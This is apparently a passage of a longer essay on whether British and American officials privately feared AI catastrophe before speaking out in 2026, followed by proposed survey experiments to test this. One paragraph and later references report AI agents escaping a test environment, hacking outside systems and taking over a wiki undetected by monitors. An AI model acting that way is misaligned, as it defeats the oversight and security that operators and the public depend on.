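Serving ministers are the most important people missing from the list. Fifteen former ministers signed the September letter, along with Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. By convention, serving ministers must support the government's policy in public or resign. They therefore resemble the civil servant who stays silent however many colleagues speak, and their absence is almost no evidence of what they think.

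Their answers in Parliament are no more revealing. In November 2025 Baroness Lloyd, a minister, said in reply to a question about superintelligence that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" but that the possibility of its development "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). Three weeks later Kanishka Narayan, another minister, answered a different question in the same words. Officials had evidently agreed on the wording.

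Ministers could still talk about catastrophe when the government's position allowed it. At the Munich Security Conference in early 2025, when ControlAI had few supporters, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". García Martínez quotes him in her briefings. Kyle cited an expert report led by Bengio, so he too relied on scientists' authority. His speech is evidence against the view that the subject was taboo in British politics until backbenchers began signing the statement.

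The government resisted a ban specifically. In January 2026 a minister answered the call for a moratorium by arguing that the UK would be safer if it led in developing and using AI (Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*). In September the government declined to support Sobel's bill but said it was exploring narrower measures (Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). A minister could sincerely hold that position whether they feared superintelligence or thought the whole idea absurd.

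Ministers and backbenchers had also been hearing from different people. lgonza found records of at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI, which had concentrated on backbenchers. More signatures from backbenchers might still push the government to change its position. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover.

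## Congress in September 2026: hidden concern or new alarm

ControlAI took about a year to collect 100 signatures from UK parliamentarians, whereas dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action on AI within three days of a researcher's resignation. This was a preference cascade if the members had feared an AI catastrophe for years and kept quiet, but they may have had no concern to hide until the news alarmed them that week.

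### From a quiet roundtable to a viral post

On April 16, 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable with AI executives and academics. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether any panelist felt that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to put guardrails in place, and pictured the house on fire in ten years. Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, said he didn't think AI was going to kill everyone, but wanted the government to fund safety research. Many members also worried about Claude Mythos, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office.

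A Republican could therefore raise the subject in front of colleagues and a reporter five months before Coxon resigned. But the other members mostly had other concerns. One asked about pornographic deepfakes, another about federal workers pasting sensitive data into chatbots, and a third about how districts could attract AI companies.

In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents also took over a German wiki for two months. No monitoring system caught the takeover, and two outside researchers discovered it by searching the internet, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests (Axios, *AI's manifesto war*, 2026).

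Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act within days of the Hugging Face incident, according to the policy podcast The Framework (2026). The bill would require developers to give people a way to shut their systems down. On July 30 Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, said that she and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, would advance a bill on AI risks "immediately" after the August recess (Whitford 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*).

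On September 3, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence (Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity". The first half of the definition would also cover most of what people call AGI. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules, and violating the ban could carry up to 20 years in prison.

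Jacob Coxon posted his resignation on X on Tuesday, September 8. He was 27 and had worked at Anthropic for four months, after a longer period at OpenAI. He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, and said that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that two more Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon.

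By Friday morning, Solender reported that dozens of members, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, wrote that "Washington needs to wake up", according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026). Ruben Gallego, also an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, an idea Lieu had already pitched privately to Democratic leaders.

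### An old warning with a larger audience

Coxon acknowledged that he had revealed no secret about what AI leaders believe, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*. Hinton had left Google in 2023 to give a similar warning, and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed their open letter that July.

The size of the audience was new. Jan Leike's post on resigning from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, which warned that "the world is in peril", drew about a million in two days. Coxon's post had passed 70 million by the following evening, when it led the PBS News Hour. It later passed 110 million, about 18 times Leike's total.

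The episode is unusually useful for testing theories of preference falsification and common knowledge because the message changed much less than its publicity did. After the post led the evening news, Helen Marsh could be sure that Tom Reid had heard the warning and that he would assume she had too. Few of the earlier warnings could have given her that confidence. The warning was now common knowledge, but the two officials' fear of it was not.

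The comparison has flaws. Lichtenberg treats 100 million views as 100 million accounts that support the warning, but one person can account for several views, and some people looked in order to scoff. Leike's message was also much milder. In the passage Lichtenberg quotes, he complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", not that everyone might die by 2030. Hubinger's agreement also strengthened the warning, since he still worked for Anthropic and spoke out weeks before a planned sale of its shares to the public. A member of Congress who had never heard a researcher put a number on the risk of extinction could have learned a great deal that week, even if specialists thought none of it was new.

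### The case for a preference cascade

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wrote that a preference cascade was already under way when Coxon resigned, and that the resignation turned it into an avalanche. Some evidence supports his account. Members of Congress spoke within days, too soon for most of them to have studied the subject from scratch, and some belonged to the party of a president who was calling the danger a hoax. Crane's question in April also suggests that at least one member was already worried.

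Members had been hinting at concern for longer than that. After a briefing for all senators in 2023, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told reporters that the "general consensus" was that AI could improve people's lives "if it doesn't kill us first" (Washington Examiner's *'AI 101' briefing draws strong interest from senators*). If he meant it, he already thought his colleagues were worried, which counts against premise 3. He may instead have been joking, which would have let him mention the fear without having to defend it.

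The trouble is that many of the most prominent speakers had been open about their concern before Coxon's post.

| Member | Before September 8, 2026 | After Coxon's post |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders | Cited warnings of AI catastrophe in a March bill; announced the superintelligence ban | Promoted the ban and invited senators to a briefing |
| Casar | Announced the ban with Sanders | Called the situation an emergency |
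| Lieu | Signed the 2023 statement; introduced the Kill Switch Act | Promoted the same act |
| Moran | Introduced the Kill Switch Act with Lieu | Asked for prudence and said "we need AI to flourish" |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Introduced a bill on evaluating AI risks in 2025 | Pressed leaders for a vote on it |
| Klobuchar and Thune | Planned a bill on AI risks | Negotiated over a bill with Ted Cruz |
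| Cruz | Argued against regulating AI | Called the risk "scary as hell" but also suspected companies of rent-seeking |

Coxon gave three members of Congress a bigger audience for positions they already held. Sanders's March bill would have halted data center construction, and its first finding was that experts and industry leaders had warned of "catastrophic consequences" (*Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office). Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had proposed requiring developers to give the Department of Energy information about advanced systems before deploying them (*Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Sen. Josh Hawley's office).

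Cruz changed his tone the most, but he said different things to different audiences in the same month. He may have been both frightened by the technology and suspicious of the companies, or he may have been telling each audience what it wanted to hear.

Any preference cascade would have to be among the less prominent members. If "dozens" means 60, and includes all of the roughly 20 members in the LessWrong count who already took AGI seriously in public, that leaves 40 whose silence might have concealed a fear. Johnny Olszewski, Joe Morelle and Greg Landsman, all House Democrats, told Solender what they wanted Congress to do, but in their quoted remarks they didn't say how long they had been worried.

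None of the members Solender quotes said they had hidden a fear of extinction. This is only weak evidence against the cascade, because admitting to a hidden fear would invite the question of why they had stayed silent about a threat to everyone's life. But Kuran expects latecomers to a popular cause to exaggerate how long they have believed in it. Claims of long-held worry would have been easy to make that week and would have made a politician look farsighted.

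Several members instead described Congress as asleep. Kelly wanted Washington to wake up, and Sanders told NPR that Congress had received a "wake-up call" (Fadel (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders says Congress has gotten a 'wake-up call'*). Both know their colleagues, and their words suggest inattention more than suppressed fear. But a senator seeking votes would be unlikely to accuse colleagues of cowardice, even if he suspected it.

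### The July incident

Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, compares years of earlier warnings to matches struck over damp ground. In its account, the Hugging Face incident and an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics dried the ground in 2026, and Coxon happened to strike the next match. When *Wired* asked Coxon why his post had spread when so many others hadn't, he also credited timing and pointed to the recent escapes from test environments.

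The dates support this account. The Kill Switch Act, the Klobuchar–Thune plan and the superintelligence ban all came after the incident and before the resignation. When Sanders announced the ban, he said that nearly every day brought "a frightening new story" about companies losing control of their technology, according to Common Dreams.

Hawley and Blumenthal came close to describing a change of mind. They wrote to congressional leaders that recent hacking by rogue AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about whether such agents could wreak havoc on the country's computer systems (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). They credited the hacking, rather than the discovery that other senators were worried. Their letter also concerns cyberattacks, which a senator can fear without expecting extinction.

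Coxon's resignation can't have started the effort to write a safety bill, because Klobuchar had announced one with Thune almost six weeks earlier. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that people familiar with the talks between Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune told Semafor his resignation had largely motivated their bill. His post may have sped up the negotiations or made Cruz keener to take part.

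The July incident doesn't explain why dozens of members waited several weeks, until after Coxon's post, to voice alarm about it. They may have needed time to absorb what had happened, since investigators were still publishing details in September. Or the incident may have worried them in July, but they weren't yet willing to say so, in which case they hid their fear for weeks rather than years. A short cascade of that kind would fit both the incident and the sudden burst of statements, but it wouldn't support the claim that officials had been secretly afraid since 2023.

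### Angry voters and an approaching election

One of Lichtenberg's two further explanations is an availability or informational cascade, in which the warning spread because people kept hearing it or copied one another.

The other is anger over data centers. Opposition became a majority view in polls in February and March 2026. By September, 64 percent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said it was not a good thing to build data centers rapidly, and 77 percent worried about higher electricity rates. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who belong to different parties and had welcomed the industry, moved over the summer to pause or restrict construction.

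That anger can't be the whole explanation. Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning, and few people noticed. A politician who wanted to please voters worried about their electricity bills could talk about those bills. House Speaker Mike Johnson did roughly that when he scheduled a vote on a narrow data center bill and gave no sign of planning a broader one on AI.

AI companies' unpopularity could still have made it safer for officials to attack them. In the earlier example, the penalty for voicing alarm was 6 − 10s, where s is the share of colleagues who had spoken. An official who valued honesty at 2 waited until s reached 0.4. If public anger at the industry cut the initial penalty from 6 to 3, the same official would speak once s reached 0.1. Anger over data centers may therefore have helped officials voice a fear of extinction they had been hiding. It would also have made feigning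 alarm more attractive. A skeptic who lost 2 by pretending would now gain overall once s passed 0.5, instead of 0.8.

The midterm elections were eight weeks away when Coxon resigned. The House had four more days in session before Election Day, so its members could demand urgent action with little risk of having to vote on it. Many Democrats promised to deal with AI in 2027 if they won, and Morelle said Republicans "should be ashamed" of having done nothing. Members' positions on AI were already strikingly partisan in June (NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*). The election can explain why so many Democrats spoke and why they blamed Republicans.

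It does less to explain the Republicans. Luna was asking her own party's Speaker for a special session, and the Republicans who told MS NOW that they took the risks seriously were contradicting their president. They may have had their own voters to please. Steve Bannon, the right-wing media host, spoke at the same Washington conference on AI as Sanders that month (CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon*). Republicans might be able to quote Bannon to voters who would not be moved by Hinton.

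Interconnects suggests that most politicians were simply joining a popular cause. As evidence of media planning, it notes that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal*, and that Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. It speculates that Coxon alerted advocacy groups in advance, and that some prominent politicians may have heard too. If so, the first statements were less spontaneous than they looked. But this is a guess by a supporter of open models, who fears that the alarm will lead to restrictions on them.

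Campaigners had been warning the public for months. By April, Jeffrey Ladish, a founder of the nonprofit Palisade Research, had appeared with Sanders in a viral video about superhuman AI, as part of a wider effort to warn a mass audience about extinction, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Some members of Congress may have heard the argument from constituents before they heard it from Coxon.

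### Doubts that members kept private

The member who most clearly hid an opinion that week was a skeptic. The senior committee Democrat would tell Solender only anonymously that Coxon was wrong, while fellow Democrats were publicly calling for urgent action. The lawmaker may have wanted to avoid criticism from worried voters, or just a quarrel with friends. A reader who counted public statements would have missed this disagreement.

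One anonymous remark can't establish how common such doubts were. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that the public warnings concealed wider disagreement. Some members also privately disliked the proposed select committee because it might take business away from their own committees, an objection unrelated to whether AI is dangerous.

The senior committee Democrat who thinks Coxon was wrong may matter more than most of the people who spoke, because this lawmaker may soon decide which AI bills get a hearing. The Democrats won both chambers in November, and a party's senior member on a committee usually becomes chair when the party wins a majority. That won't happen if the lawmaker has left Congress or lost the senior post.

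Skeptics in the administration did not need anonymity. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the warnings at a defense conference. According to The Korea Daily, his department had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk and was in a legal dispute with the company at the time. This gave him an institutional reason to belittle its researchers.

### From the Senate briefing to December

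On September 9 Sanders invited all senators to a private briefing, citing Coxon's post in his letter (Curi (2026), in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*). The announced speakers for September 16 were Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. No AI company was due to speak. With no cameras in the room, senators who attended could see which colleagues had come and how they reacted. This could correct mistaken beliefs about colleagues' views more directly than a list of scientists' names. Tegmark said afterward that concern was finally breaking through in Washington (Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*), but he has campaigned on the issue for years and had an interest in saying so.

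On September 13, Hakeem Jeffries, who led the House Democrats, called on lawmakers to "act urgently" (ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026)), while Johnson warned against smothering American innovation. Two members from opposite parties founded a caucus for small AI businesses, and two others promoted a broad regulatory bill called the Frontier Act. Sanders and Casar unveiled the text of their ban on September 23 (PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026)). By then, the House was due to have left for its six-week recess.

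House Democrats chose Lieu for their new leadership team on November 18 (Williams, 2026, *House Democrats Select New Leadership Team for 2027*). He had signed the 2023 statement on extinction and spent the autumn promoting a kill switch. His colleagues may have chosen him for other reasons, but speaking openly evidently didn't ruin his career. At least among Democrats, members who stayed silent for fear of losing their party's respect may have overestimated that risk.

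Members were still talking about AI in late November, though often about issues other than catastrophe. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) listed the inquiries that lawmakers said they would pursue once Democrats took control on January 3, 2027. Its ten headings included data centers, surveillance, and AI companies and policy, but none was specifically about extinction or loss of control. In the newest entry, Jeffries promised to investigate the chipmaker Nvidia and the Commerce Department after the company reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive. Gallego, who had proposed the select committee in September, also appeared in that entry.

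This looks more like a reaction to the news than a lasting release of suppressed fear, since members who had finally admitted that AI might kill everyone would have little reason to drop the subject. But an inquiry into AI companies could easily cover loss of control, and the list leaves out bills and speeches. The select committee will be a better test. Jeffries had not decided whether to support it when Solender reported on the idea in September, and as the Democrats' choice for Speaker, he will be well placed to create it in January.

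## Studies that could separate the explanations

To tell whether officials had been hiding their concern or had only recently become alarmed, a researcher has to find out what they thought before they spoke publicly. But officials who hide a fear from voters may also hide it from researchers. Survey researchers have long faced the same problem when asking about racial prejudice, vote buying and drug use.

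### Hiding an answer in a count

Their best-known solution in political science is the list experiment. Suppose a researcher randomly divides congressional staffers into two groups. One group reads four harmless statements, such as "I have worked for more than one member of Congress," and each person reports only how many of the four are true. The other group reads the same four plus a sensitive one, "I worry that advanced AI could kill most people on Earth." Since chance decided who got the longer list, the extra statement should account for any systematic difference between the groups:

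share worried = average count with five statements − average count with four

If the averages are 2.4 and 2.0, about 40 percent of staffers are worried, though the researcher can't tell which ones.

This privacy makes the estimate much less precise, because the harmless statements add variation that has nothing to do with AI. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1 and each group contains 200 officials, the standard error of the difference is

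√(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.1

The 95 percent confidence interval for the true share then extends about 20 points either way, from 20 to 60 percent. Narrowing it to 5 points either way would take about 3,070 officials in each group.

The survey in which Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found that senior congressional staff misjudged their constituents also included a list experiment. The sensitive statement was that the staffer had developed a new perspective on a policy after speaking with a group that had given money to their member. Staffers agreed with an average of 3.30 statements when the list included this one and 2.84 when it did not, which implies that about 45 percent had done so. But the standard error was 0.27, so the 95 percent interval runs from below zero to 98 percent. Only 101 people took the survey, or 9.6 percent of those invited. Even if everyone invited had answered, the interval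 would have extended 12 percentage points on either side of the estimate, assuming a standard deviation of 1.

LegBranch's *Staff have the skills to assist Congress, but they need more resources* (2018) describes a survey sent to a larger pool of more than 12,000 congressional staff. At the same response rate, that pool would yield about 1,150 answers and, again, an interval of about 12 points either way. Most of the additional people would be junior staff, whose jobs require them to stay silent.

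The list also fails to protect some of the people it is meant for, because a staffer who agrees with all five statements reveals that she is worried. *Confidence interval for the sensitive fraction in Item Count Technique model* (2024) describes a remedy that replaces the harmless statements with a number that has no fixed maximum. For example, one group might report how many flights they took last year, while people in the other group report their flights and add one if they are worried about AI. In a later version, worried people add one in one group and subtract one in the other. The group averages then differ by twice the share of worried people, which halves the standard error of the estimated share for a given spread of answers. But the number of flights varies a lot between people, and with a standard deviation of 3 and 200 people per group, the confidence interval would still extend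 29 percentage points either way.

It may be better to ask staffers directly. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) compared 30 years of list experiments with direct questions and found that people's reluctance to answer honestly usually shifted the results by less than 10 percentage points. In the paper's theory, a staffer would misreport only if she had somebody in mind, such as her boss, believed that he could learn her answer and that he preferred a particular one, and expected to suffer for giving a different one. If she trusts the researcher to keep her answer from him, she has no reason to lie on his account.

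Suppose 40 percent of staffers are worried but a quarter of those deny it when asked directly. About 30 percent will say they are worried, 10 points too low. With 400 respondents, the direct question's typical error from lies and chance combined is about 10 points, the same as the list experiment's. With 100 respondents, the typical error is 11 points for the direct question and 20 for the list experiment. For a survey as small as the one congressional staff answered, the direct question would be much more accurate despite the lies.

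### Putin's popularity, measured twice

*Is Putin's popularity real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) used list experiments to check whether Russians were lying to pollsters about Vladimir Putin. In January 2015, the researchers asked about 1,600 people how many politicians on a list they supported. The average was 1.11 for a list of three other politicians and 1.92 when Putin was added, which implies that 81 percent supported him. Asked directly, 86 percent said they did. The gap was small enough to be due to chance, so the researchers concluded that his popularity was mostly genuine.

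When Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2020 and 2021 (*Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, 2023), the list estimates were 9 to 23 points lower than the direct ones. In March 2021, for example, 63 percent of respondents said they supported Putin, but one list implied that only 40 percent did. Fear was an obvious explanation because Russia had become more repressive, but the experiment produced similar gaps for leaders Russians had little reason to lie about. Support for Fidel Castro was 56 percent by direct question and 34 percent by list. For the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, who died in 1982, it was 61 and 39 percent.

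Respondents seem to have counted too few names when the list was longer, an error called artificial deflation. They probably weren't pretending to like Castro. The researchers couldn't rule out that some Russians were hiding their opposition to Putin, but thought it more plausible that he was roughly as popular as the polls suggested. Without the comparisons to Castro and Brezhnev, they could easily have reported a large hidden opposition.

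A list experiment on AI could err in either direction. If staffers undercount longer lists, the estimate will miss some of the worried ones. Careless answers can inflate it, because random counts pull the estimate toward 50 percent. If 10 percent of staffers are worried and a fifth of all respondents answer at random, the estimate will be 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50, or 18 percent. A campaigner could then claim that nearly half of the worried staffers were hiding their worry when none were. Researchers could detect such errors with a second list that adds a statement nobody would lie about, such as "I have visited Canada," but they would need more respondents.

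### Telling people what others think

A count of worried officials would test premise 1 of the shared-concern explanation, that many were worried. Testing whether officials would act differently if they knew the count requires an experiment that corrects their beliefs about how many of their colleagues are worried.

*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) reports a study of 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. The men came in groups of about 30 from the same area, and each knew 15 of the others on average. In an anonymous survey on their phones, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. About three-quarters of the men underestimated how many others in the room had agreed, even though there was a prize for the best guess.

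The researchers then showed a random half of the men the true figure for their session. Finally, each man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. The sign-up rate was 23 percent among men who hadn't seen the figure and about 9 points higher among those who had. Men who had guessed too low accounted for the increase. Three to five months later, 16 percent of the wives of men who had seen the figure had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent of the other wives, and 6 percent had interviewed for one, compared with 1 percent. The study was too small to show whether more of them had found work.

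The men read the figure on their own phones, with no public announcement, so correcting private beliefs can be enough to change behavior. That is encouraging for campaigners who brief legislators one at a time. But unlike a Saudi husband, an official who might be punished for speaking alone needs others to speak out at the same time.

Persuasion is also hard to rule out, because the researchers didn't ask the men for their own opinions again after showing them the figure. Among the 65 who had opposed women's work, the sign-up rate roughly doubled from 10.7 percent, although the group is so small that the difference could be due to chance. These men may have changed their minds, or they may have cared a lot about what their neighbors thought.

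The wording of the question also matters. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students at King Saud University, largely confirmed that people underestimated support for women working, but found markedly different patterns for questions about the effects on the family. Officials might likewise underestimate how much their colleagues worry about "AI risks" but not how much they worry about extinction.

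*From Extreme to Mainstream* (Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin, 2020) reports an experiment that did compare public and private behavior. The researchers recruited 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area in 2018. They truthfully told some that Donald Trump had won the metropolitan area in 2016 and others that Hillary Clinton had won the county. They then offered everyone a cash bonus for authorizing a donation to a strongly anti-immigration group. Half of the participants learned that a website would show only overall percentages. The others got the impression that neighbors in the study would be able to see their decision.

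| What participants read | Authorized the donation in private | Authorized the donation in public |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton won | 30% | 20% |
| Trump won | 31% | 33% |

Private donations were almost the same in both groups, so the news about Trump doesn't seem to have made anyone more hostile to immigrants, but it made people who were already hostile more willing to show it. Participants who had read that Trump won also thought anti-immigrant opinions were more common locally (50 percent on average, against 43 percent), though they gave these estimates after deciding about the donation. If an expert statement worked by revealing shared concern, it would have to produce the same pattern among officials.

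Learning what other people think can also change private opinion. *Endogenous Popularity* (2024) reports that information about Putin's popularity changed the share of Russians who supported him, and list experiments suggested that people had really changed their minds. If a staffer becomes more worried after learning that her colleagues are worried, she may have concluded that they know something, or she may just be conforming.

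These are some of the clearer results in a large field. *Misperceptions About Others* (Bursztyn and Yang, 2022) reviewed 81 papers. In about 40 percent of the studies that compared people's beliefs with the truth, a correction moved those beliefs at least halfway to the true figure. Behavior was harder to change. The review measured a correction's effect as a percentage of the people who weren't already doing the behavior, which for the Saudi sign-ups is 9/77, or about 12 percent. Only about a third of the studies exceeded 10 percent, and the vast majority of those measured behavior immediately. Few studies measured it both immediately and later, so the long-term results might be weaker because beliefs faded or because those studies chose behaviors that were harder to change. For officials, a pledge signed in the room would therefore be weaker evidence than a speech four months later.

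Bursztyn and Yang also found that people judge their own group more accurately than other groups. Helen Marsh, the invented legislator, may have a good idea of what her own party thinks about AI but a poor idea of what the other party does.

### An experiment with legislative staff

Nobody seems to have run such a study on AI catastrophe with officials. Researchers could begin by confidentially asking legislative staff how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, whether the government should act to prevent one, and how many of every 100 staffers they think are worried. To avoid attracting mainly people who already care about the subject, the researchers could put these questions in a general survey about technology, much as the Saudi study hid its questions among others about the labor market.

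A few weeks later, the staffers would attend sessions in groups of about 20. Some would get a message describing what experts think and naming well-known signatories of expert statements. Others would learn how many staffers in the first survey were worried, but no names, so that they couldn't cite a respected colleague as cover. A comparison group would read a neutral description of AI catastrophe that didn't mention anyone's opinion of it.

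The researchers would also randomize how staffers got the message. In private sessions, each staffer would read it alone on a phone, knowing that others in the room might have a different message. In group sessions, a facilitator would read it aloud while everyone watched the same screen. All the staffers would then answer the original questions again in confidence and decide whether to sign a real letter asking congressional leaders for hearings on AI catastrophe. A random half would get a version of the letter that showed their names, while the rest would get one that showed only the number of signatures.

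| Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| The message about colleagues raises estimates of their worry, and more staffers who were already worried sign by name. Private worry stays the same. | Shared concern |
| The message about colleagues has a much larger effect when the facilitator reads it aloud. | Shared concern, with common knowledge needed as well as an accurate number |
| The message about experts raises private worry, and more staffers sign whether or not the letter shows their names. | Persuasion |
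| The message about experts leads more worried staffers to sign by name but changes neither their private worry nor their estimates of colleagues. | Cover |
| The neutral description works as well as either message, and the effect is gone four months later. | Attention |
| Neither message nor the neutral description changes anything. | No effect, or one too small to detect |

The best way to test shared concern is to study worried staffers who had misjudged how many of their colleagues were worried too. If they learn that the true number is 25 in 100, someone who had guessed 5 should become more willing to sign by name, and someone who had guessed 50 should become less willing. The effect of persuasion by the experts wouldn't depend on the earlier guess in this way.

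If both messages were more effective when the facilitator read them aloud, people might just have paid more attention to a voice than to a phone. The researchers could check by asking everyone afterward what the message said and how many people in the room they thought had received it.

The main difficulty is recruiting enough participants. Suppose 400 staffers are divided evenly among the four combinations of message and delivery method, and 40 of the 100 in each group were already worried. If about 20 percent of the worried staffers in one group would sign by name, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 25 points or more between that group and another. The Saudi effect was 9 points. Detecting a rise from 20 to 29 percent would take about 350 worried people in each group, or around 3,500 participants in total, and more if people in the same session influence one another.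 Congress doesn't have enough senior staff for that. The 50 US state legislatures have more than 7,000 members, plus staff, but state legislators might face different penalties from members of Congress.

ControlAI, an advocacy group, could run a simpler experiment by randomly choosing whether each of its ordinary emails to UK parliamentarians featured the experts who had warned of extinction, the parliamentarians who had signed its statement, or neither. With 600 recipients per version and a signing rate of 2 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between two versions would extend 1.6 percentage points either way. The results would show which version gets more signatures but not why, since the names of other parliamentarians can reassure recipients, persuade them and give them political cover.

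### Old notes and the order of signatures

Dated private records might establish what officials thought in 2023 or in August 2026, which no experiment run now can do. A diary entry, a text to a colleague or a draft speech with the word "extinction" crossed out would show that an official was worried before it was popular, and the official might have noted in the margin why the word was removed. Researchers would have to search for these records among officials who stayed quiet as well as those who spoke, because otherwise they would find hidden worry only where they had expected it.

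Missing records are hard to interpret because worried members may not have written anything down. Suppose researchers search the papers of 12 members who first spoke in September 2026 and find earlier notes of worry in two cases. Suppose also that 80 percent of such members would have been worried beforehand under a preference cascade, compared with 10 percent under new alarm. If three-quarters of worried members leave a written trace, finding only two favors new alarm by about 68 to 1. If only a fifth do, the same finding favors a preference cascade by about 14 to 1. Researchers could estimate the rate by checking how often the subject comes up in the private papers of members who were openly worried early on, such as Ted Lieu and Brad Sherman. However, members who were hiding a worry may have been more careful about writing it down.

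Getting access to the records would be slow. The US Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover Congress, and members decide what happens to their own papers. It is easier to request records from executive departments, but they can withhold internal deliberations and classified material.

Interviews with people who have left office would be quicker. Members who retired or lost in November 2026 will leave Congress on January 3, 2027. They will then no longer have to fear voters or party leaders, though some will want jobs in industry or government. The interviewer should ask both what they believed at the time and what they thought other members believed. Someone who claims to have been secretly worried could name a spouse, aide or friend who heard about it then, and the interviewer could question that person separately.

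Hindsight will distort even sincere accounts. A former member who didn't act in September, for example, may prefer to remember having known nothing. Researchers could avoid this problem for future events by interviewing officials now and sealing the answers until after the next burst of speeches.

The order in which people sign statements is easier to study, since organizers often know the dates. If shared concern matters, a member should be more likely to sign soon after several trusted colleagues do, even in a week with no AI news. ControlAI's records of who introduced whom would help separate a colleague's influence from a briefer's. But friends tend to resemble each other and read the same articles, so they might sign around the same time without influencing one another.

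A statement that allows anonymous signatures would provide better evidence. Suppose an official signs anonymously in March and adds her name in June, after 30 colleagues have signed. Her March signature shows that she already supported the statement, so persuasion can't explain the change. She may have learned how many colleagues agreed with her, or their names may have made it safer to add hers. An interviewer could ask which. If the organizers of *Pacing the Frontier* know how many of its anonymous signatories later added their names, they have the start of such a study, though of AI employees rather than officials.

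### Refusals, leaks and a low count

Many of the people whose opinions matter most would refuse to take part in a survey. Many staffers told Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues that their offices don't allow them to answer surveys, although some made an exception because the study was confidential and academic. The 101 who answered resembled senior staff generally in most respects, but 54 percent worked for Democrats, compared with 43 percent of all senior staff. Researchers can correct for party, but they can't easily correct for bias if frightened officials avoid surveys about what frightens them or enthusiasts seek them out. Former national security officials would be easier to recruit than serving ones, but their answers may not represent the views of those still in office.

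A leak could end an official's cooperation and perhaps their career. The researchers in the Saudi study reduced this risk by having a survey company keep the men's names and phone numbers. The researchers saw only the answers and the last three digits of each number. That might not be enough in Congress, where party, state and job title together can identify someone. Researchers could avoid collecting such details and publish no result for a group smaller than about 20. Group sessions add another risk, because anyone in the room can tell a reporter who looked worried.

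Participants will also talk to one another between sessions. If a staffer who heard the number read aloud repeats it to one who was supposed to read it alone, the difference between the two groups will shrink. The researchers could assign everyone in an office to the same kind of session, but they would then need even more participants.

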